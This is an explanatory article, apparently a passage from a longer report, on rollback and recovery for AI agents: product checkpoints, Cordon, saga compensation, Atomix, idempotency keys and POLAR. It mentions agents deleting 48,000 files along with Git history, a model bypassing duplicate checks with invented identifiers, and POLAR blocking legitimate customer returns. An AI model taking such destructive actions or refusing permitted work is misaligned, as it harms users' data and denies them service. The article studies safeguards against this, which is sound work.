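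The main objection is that the harness can't undo every change an agent makes. Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into its context (the text the model works with) and the state of the outside world. A program can always roll back the context by deleting text, but it can undo only some changes to the world.

### Checkpoints and rewinding

Several coding agents save checkpoints of the files they work on. Cline, for example, saves the current files after each tool call in a hidden Git history separate from the project's own. If something goes wrong, the user can pick an earlier checkpoint and Cline restores the files, even if neither the user nor the model anticipated the problem.

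Products differ in what their checkpoints cover. The table compares Cline with the documented behavior of Claude Code, Cursor (as of July 2025), Kiro's command-line agent, Replit and Tabnine.

| Product | What it can restore | Gaps and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files Claude changed with its editing tools | Omits files changed by shell commands |
| Cline | Files after every tool call, including ones the project's Git doesn't track | Covers only files |
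| Cursor | The agent's changes to the code | Omits the user's own edits |
| Kiro | Files changed during the session | Omits files outside the working folder, and deletes the checkpoints when the session ends |
| Replit | The app | Restores the database only if the user chooses to |
| Tabnine | Project files | Off by default, and saves nothing, without warning, if Git is missing |

The gap for shell commands matters most, because agents usually delete files with them. Claude Code can undo a bad file edit, but not a command that deletes the user's home folder. Anthropic's kit for building other agents has the same gap, because it tracks only changes made through three editing tools, according to *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*.

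Where the copies are stored also matters, because a backup that the agent can delete protects against a bad edit but not against the worst accidents. Cursor and Tabnine keep checkpoints on the user's computer, where an agent with full access might delete them along with the originals. The agent that deleted 48,000 files also deleted Git's stored versions, and at PocketOS the backups seem to have been lost with the live data.

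The harness can cause damage too. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Dmitry_Razumovskiy reported losing all unsaved Git changes while an agent was working. Cursor's team replied that checkpoints don't use those commands and that a bug appeared to have made an internal operation run them. The changes were probably recoverable, but only by someone who knew the right Git command.

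Even a perfect file checkpoint can't undo what an agent has done through outside services. Suppose an agent edits a price list and emails it to customers, and the user then rewinds to an earlier point. The old price list comes back, but the customers still have the email. If the rewind also removes the later conversation, as it does in Kiro's desktop program, the agent has no record of sending the email and may send another. *ACRFence* found that agents issue different tool calls after such a restore than they did before it, so programs that look for duplicates can miss the repeated action.

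### Holding writes back

A program can avoid some of these problems by delaying changes until the agent has finished. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a program that sits between an agent and its tools and treats a whole task as one transaction:

1. When the agent changes or deletes a file, Cordon does this in a private copy. The agent sees the new version, but the real file stays the same.
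2. When the agent sends a message or calls an outside service, Cordon puts the request in an outbox with an idempotency key.
3. Before anything takes effect, Cordon checks all the pending changes together against a set of rules.
4. If they pass, Cordon updates the real files and sends the messages. Otherwise, it discards the changes and cancels the messages.

The researchers tested Cordon on 45 tasks designed to end in a harmful action, such as leaking a secret from a log file or deleting a large number of files. An unprotected agent took the harmful action in every task. Cordon stopped it in all 45, while existing kinds of defence stopped it in only 14. But the 14 combines results from nine kinds of defence, each tested on five tasks, so a company that used several together might do better.

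One test resembles the accident with the 48,000 files. A cleanup command stayed within a folder the agent was allowed to change, so a sandbox could have let it through. Cordon counted the pending deletions and discarded them because they exceeded its limit.

All 45 tasks were dangerous, so they don't measure how often Cordon blocks harmless work. On selected ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it, succeeding on 90.0% and 87.5% of τ-bench tasks and on all the Terminal-Bench tasks.

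Chen and colleagues also compared Cordon's rollback with Git's. In 15 trials, a script made the kind of mess an agent might leave, rolled it back and checked whether work could continue. Work could continue in all 15 trials with Cordon, but in none with either of two standard Git commands, because they left behind files that Git wasn't tracking. Deleting those files as well raised Git's result to 12 of 15. Git still failed in the trials where the script had changed who could access a file.

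Holding writes back helps only if something detects the problem before the writes go through. In the migration with the mangled names, every call returns success. Cordon's tests covered leaked secrets, unauthorised changes and mass deletions, not whether copied data was correct. To save the old table, somebody would have to supply the contingency plan the agent didn't make, by adding a rule that compares the names in the two tables.

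### Cancelling steps in reverse order

An agent can't always wait until the end to make a booking, since it may need the confirmation number for its next step. In such cases, a program can use the saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed for databases in 1987. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapted it for language model agents. Each action Tᵢ has a compensating action Cᵢ. If action Tⱼ fails, the program runs

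Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

For example, a travel agency's agent might use this saga:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a $400 flight | Cancel the flight for a $50 fee |
| 2 | Book a $300 hotel room | Cancel the room for free |
| 3 | Charge the customer $700 | Refund the $700 |

If the bank declines the charge, the program cancels the room and then the flight. The customer pays nothing, but the agency loses $50, so the saga hasn't fully restored the original state.

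A timeout on the charge causes more trouble, because it leaves unclear whether there is anything to refund. If the program treats the charge as failed, it cancels both bookings, and the customer may have paid $700 for nothing. If it tries to refund the charge while the original request is still in a queue, the refund may fail and the charge may go through afterwards.

Cordon deals with similar uncertainty by stopping. If it crashes during a task and its records show that only some steps finished, it leaves the case for a person to review. It also doesn't resend a message that may have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

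*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that compensation is hard when several agents work at once. If one agent raises a price and another sends invoices based on it, restoring the old price leaves the invoices wrong.

Chang and Geng's experiments don't show how well compensation works. The travel booking in their paper illustrates the design, but the tests, run in March 2025, gave four models four scheduling problems about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding. The paper discusses the mistakes in the resulting schedules. In one problem, a traffic alert arrived at 1:00 p.m., and DeepSeek R1 made a new plan in which a driver left for the airport just after the alert, although in the original plan he had already arrived there at 12:40.

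SagaLLM's permanent log of completed actions is a sensible remedy for that mistake. But no booking failed in these tests, and Chang and Geng don't report a recovery rate. They also say that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, although they describe GPT-o1's new schedule as feasible.

### Combining delay and compensation

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches. When an agent arranges a trip, their program makes the bookings immediately and cancels them in reverse order if a later step fails. It holds back the confirmation email until the other steps have succeeded, and meanwhile returns a message to the agent that the email is queued.

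The test used workflows that failed before finishing, so no emails should have gone out. The table shows how many were sent.

| Method | Wrongly sent emails, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga pattern | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and try again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with emails in the wrong class | 300 |

The saga pattern did badly because no compensating action can recall an email. Two other methods also sent none of these emails, but they needed more code for each tool. When the workflow succeeded, every method sent the email.

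In another experiment, agents running on GPT-4.1 handled customer-service tasks for a simulated shop while some of their tool calls failed. The table shows how often they completed a task without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes.

| Method | 10% of calls fail | 30% of calls fail | About 12% fail, in bursts of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 67% |
| Restore a checkpoint and try again | 63% | 53% | 57% |
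| Saga pattern | 37% | 7% | 43% |
| No protection | 27% | 0% | 60% |

Atomix's advantage over an unprotected agent is large when failures are spread out but small when they come in bursts. Bursts produce fewer separate incidents per task and may be more realistic, since a server that goes down often stays down for several calls. Each figure comes from only 30 tasks, so gaps of around ten points could be due to chance. The researchers also wrote their own versions of the competing methods, which may differ from the products companies use.

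Atomix depends on a developer putting each action in the right class. When the researchers deliberately misclassified emails, 300 of the 500 went out. The right class can also depend on the setup. Waghmare and Sufi's program may class an action as restorable because a backup exists, but whoever runs the agent has to provide that backup.

### Tools that require a key

A service can also protect itself from repeated requests. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a work-order system whose tools require an idempotency key for every write, which removes the risk that the agent forgets to include one. In LIMBO, making keys optional was enough to prevent most duplicates.

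The system computes the key from parts of the request that the tool's developer chose, such as the shop and the type of repair, and recognises repeats for 24 hours by default. The model therefore can't bypass the protection by inventing a new identifier for an old operation, as gpt-oss-20b did after crashes.

The developer still has to choose the right parts for the key. If it includes only the shop and the type of repair, and two coffee machines break on the same day, the service treats the second report as a repeat and nobody fixes the second machine. If the key also includes the agent's description, a retry that says "mend" instead of "repair" creates a duplicate.

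Pan and Hou compared their tools with conventional ones on 50 tasks, using the model MiniMax-M2.7 for both. With the new tools, agents succeeded on 88% of tasks instead of 64% and recovered from 8 of 11 errors instead of 2 of 16. But unlike the conventional tools, the new ones also accepted descriptions such as "downtown branch" in place of exact identifiers, suggested next steps, and in some cases previewed a change or checked it afterwards.

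Keys may have contributed little to these gains. Agents completed 12 more tasks with the new tools, and errors from made-up identifiers fell by the same number. Pan and Hou don't report how many duplicates the keys prevented. The new tools were also slower, averaging 4.6 seconds compared with 3.1, and used about 37% more text. The paper's comparison shows an increase of 680 tokens (pieces of text) per task, although the paper describes a net saving of that amount.

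### Writing the recovery plan before approval

The methods so far protect against failure without producing a plan for it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have a program look for a recovery plan before it lets an agent change anything. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR checks the current data and searches for a sequence of actions that would undo it. Each step in the sequence gets a score:

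- An exact inverse scores up to 1.
- An inverse that works only under certain conditions scores slightly less if they hold, and 0 if they don't.
- A compensating action scores less, depending on what it fails to restore.
- A step with no remedy scores 0.

The score of the whole sequence π is that of its weakest step u:

φ(π) = min φ(u)

POLAR blocks the change if it finds no complete sequence or the score is below 0.80. For example, if one step has an exact inverse (1.00) and the agent can reverse another for a fee (0.81), the sequence scores 0.81 and passes. Adding a step with no remedy lowers the score to 0.

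Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. It raised the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.35 to 0.46, but the stronger Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.66 to 0.54. On retail tasks, five of the six models did worse, and POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which are legitimate customer requests.

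Even where scores rose, looking for a recovery plan may not have helped. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, the researchers removed so many of the rules that POLAR blocked almost every change. This version raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent may make so many wrong changes that blocking almost all changes improves its score.

POLAR comes closer than the other systems to writing the contingency plan that the agent left out. But the researchers never ran the recovery sequences, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. When POLAR finds no way to undo a change, it refuses the change. A more useful program might create a way to undo it, for instance by exporting the old table before allowing the deletion.

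### What the software still can't reach

These systems mostly move the work of foreseeing failure from the model to a developer, who has to classify actions, write compensating actions and decide what to check. This can be worthwhile, because a developer can do the work once for thousands of tasks. But the protection covers only the failures the developer thought of and the tools the software controls.

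Like other software on the agent's side, Atomix can't guarantee that two irreversible actions on different services happen together or not at all. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that the services should change, either by treating an agent's writes as tentative until the agent confirms them or by offering a way to compensate for them.

Few research systems offer even basic rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *Agent libOS* (2026) records evidence that could help someone repair an outside service, but it doesn't promise to compensate automatically or to carry out each action exactly once.

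### Whether a safety net makes people careless

Some makers of coding agents encourage users to rely on checkpoints. Cline tells users they can let the agent work fast and roll back mistakes instead of carefully reviewing every change, so the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero". Kiro's *Checkpoints* describes the feature as a "safety net" for trying different approaches confidently.

Skipping review can be sensible for changes that a checkpoint covers. Suppose a change has a 2% chance of causing damage that takes 30 minutes to repair by hand, and reviewing it takes 20 seconds. Without a checkpoint, the expected loss is 36 seconds, so a review that reliably catches the damage is worthwhile. If a checkpoint cuts the repair to one minute, the expected loss is 1.2 seconds and the user can reasonably skip the review. But the checkpoint may not cover shell commands. If the user stops reviewing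 those too, the expected loss from an uncovered command with the same risk and repair time is still 36 seconds.

Published measurements of whether checkpoints make users or agents less careful are hard to find. The closest evidence on agents comes from LIMBO, where GPT-6 Sol asked for help less often and caused more duplicates after being told that the harness would check its retries. That result covers only one model and one kind of safeguard. A direct test could give agents the same risky deletion with and without a message that a checkpoint exists, and count how often they inspect the target first. Half of the checkpoints should leave out the files at risk, to test whether agents find out what a checkpoint covers before relying on it.
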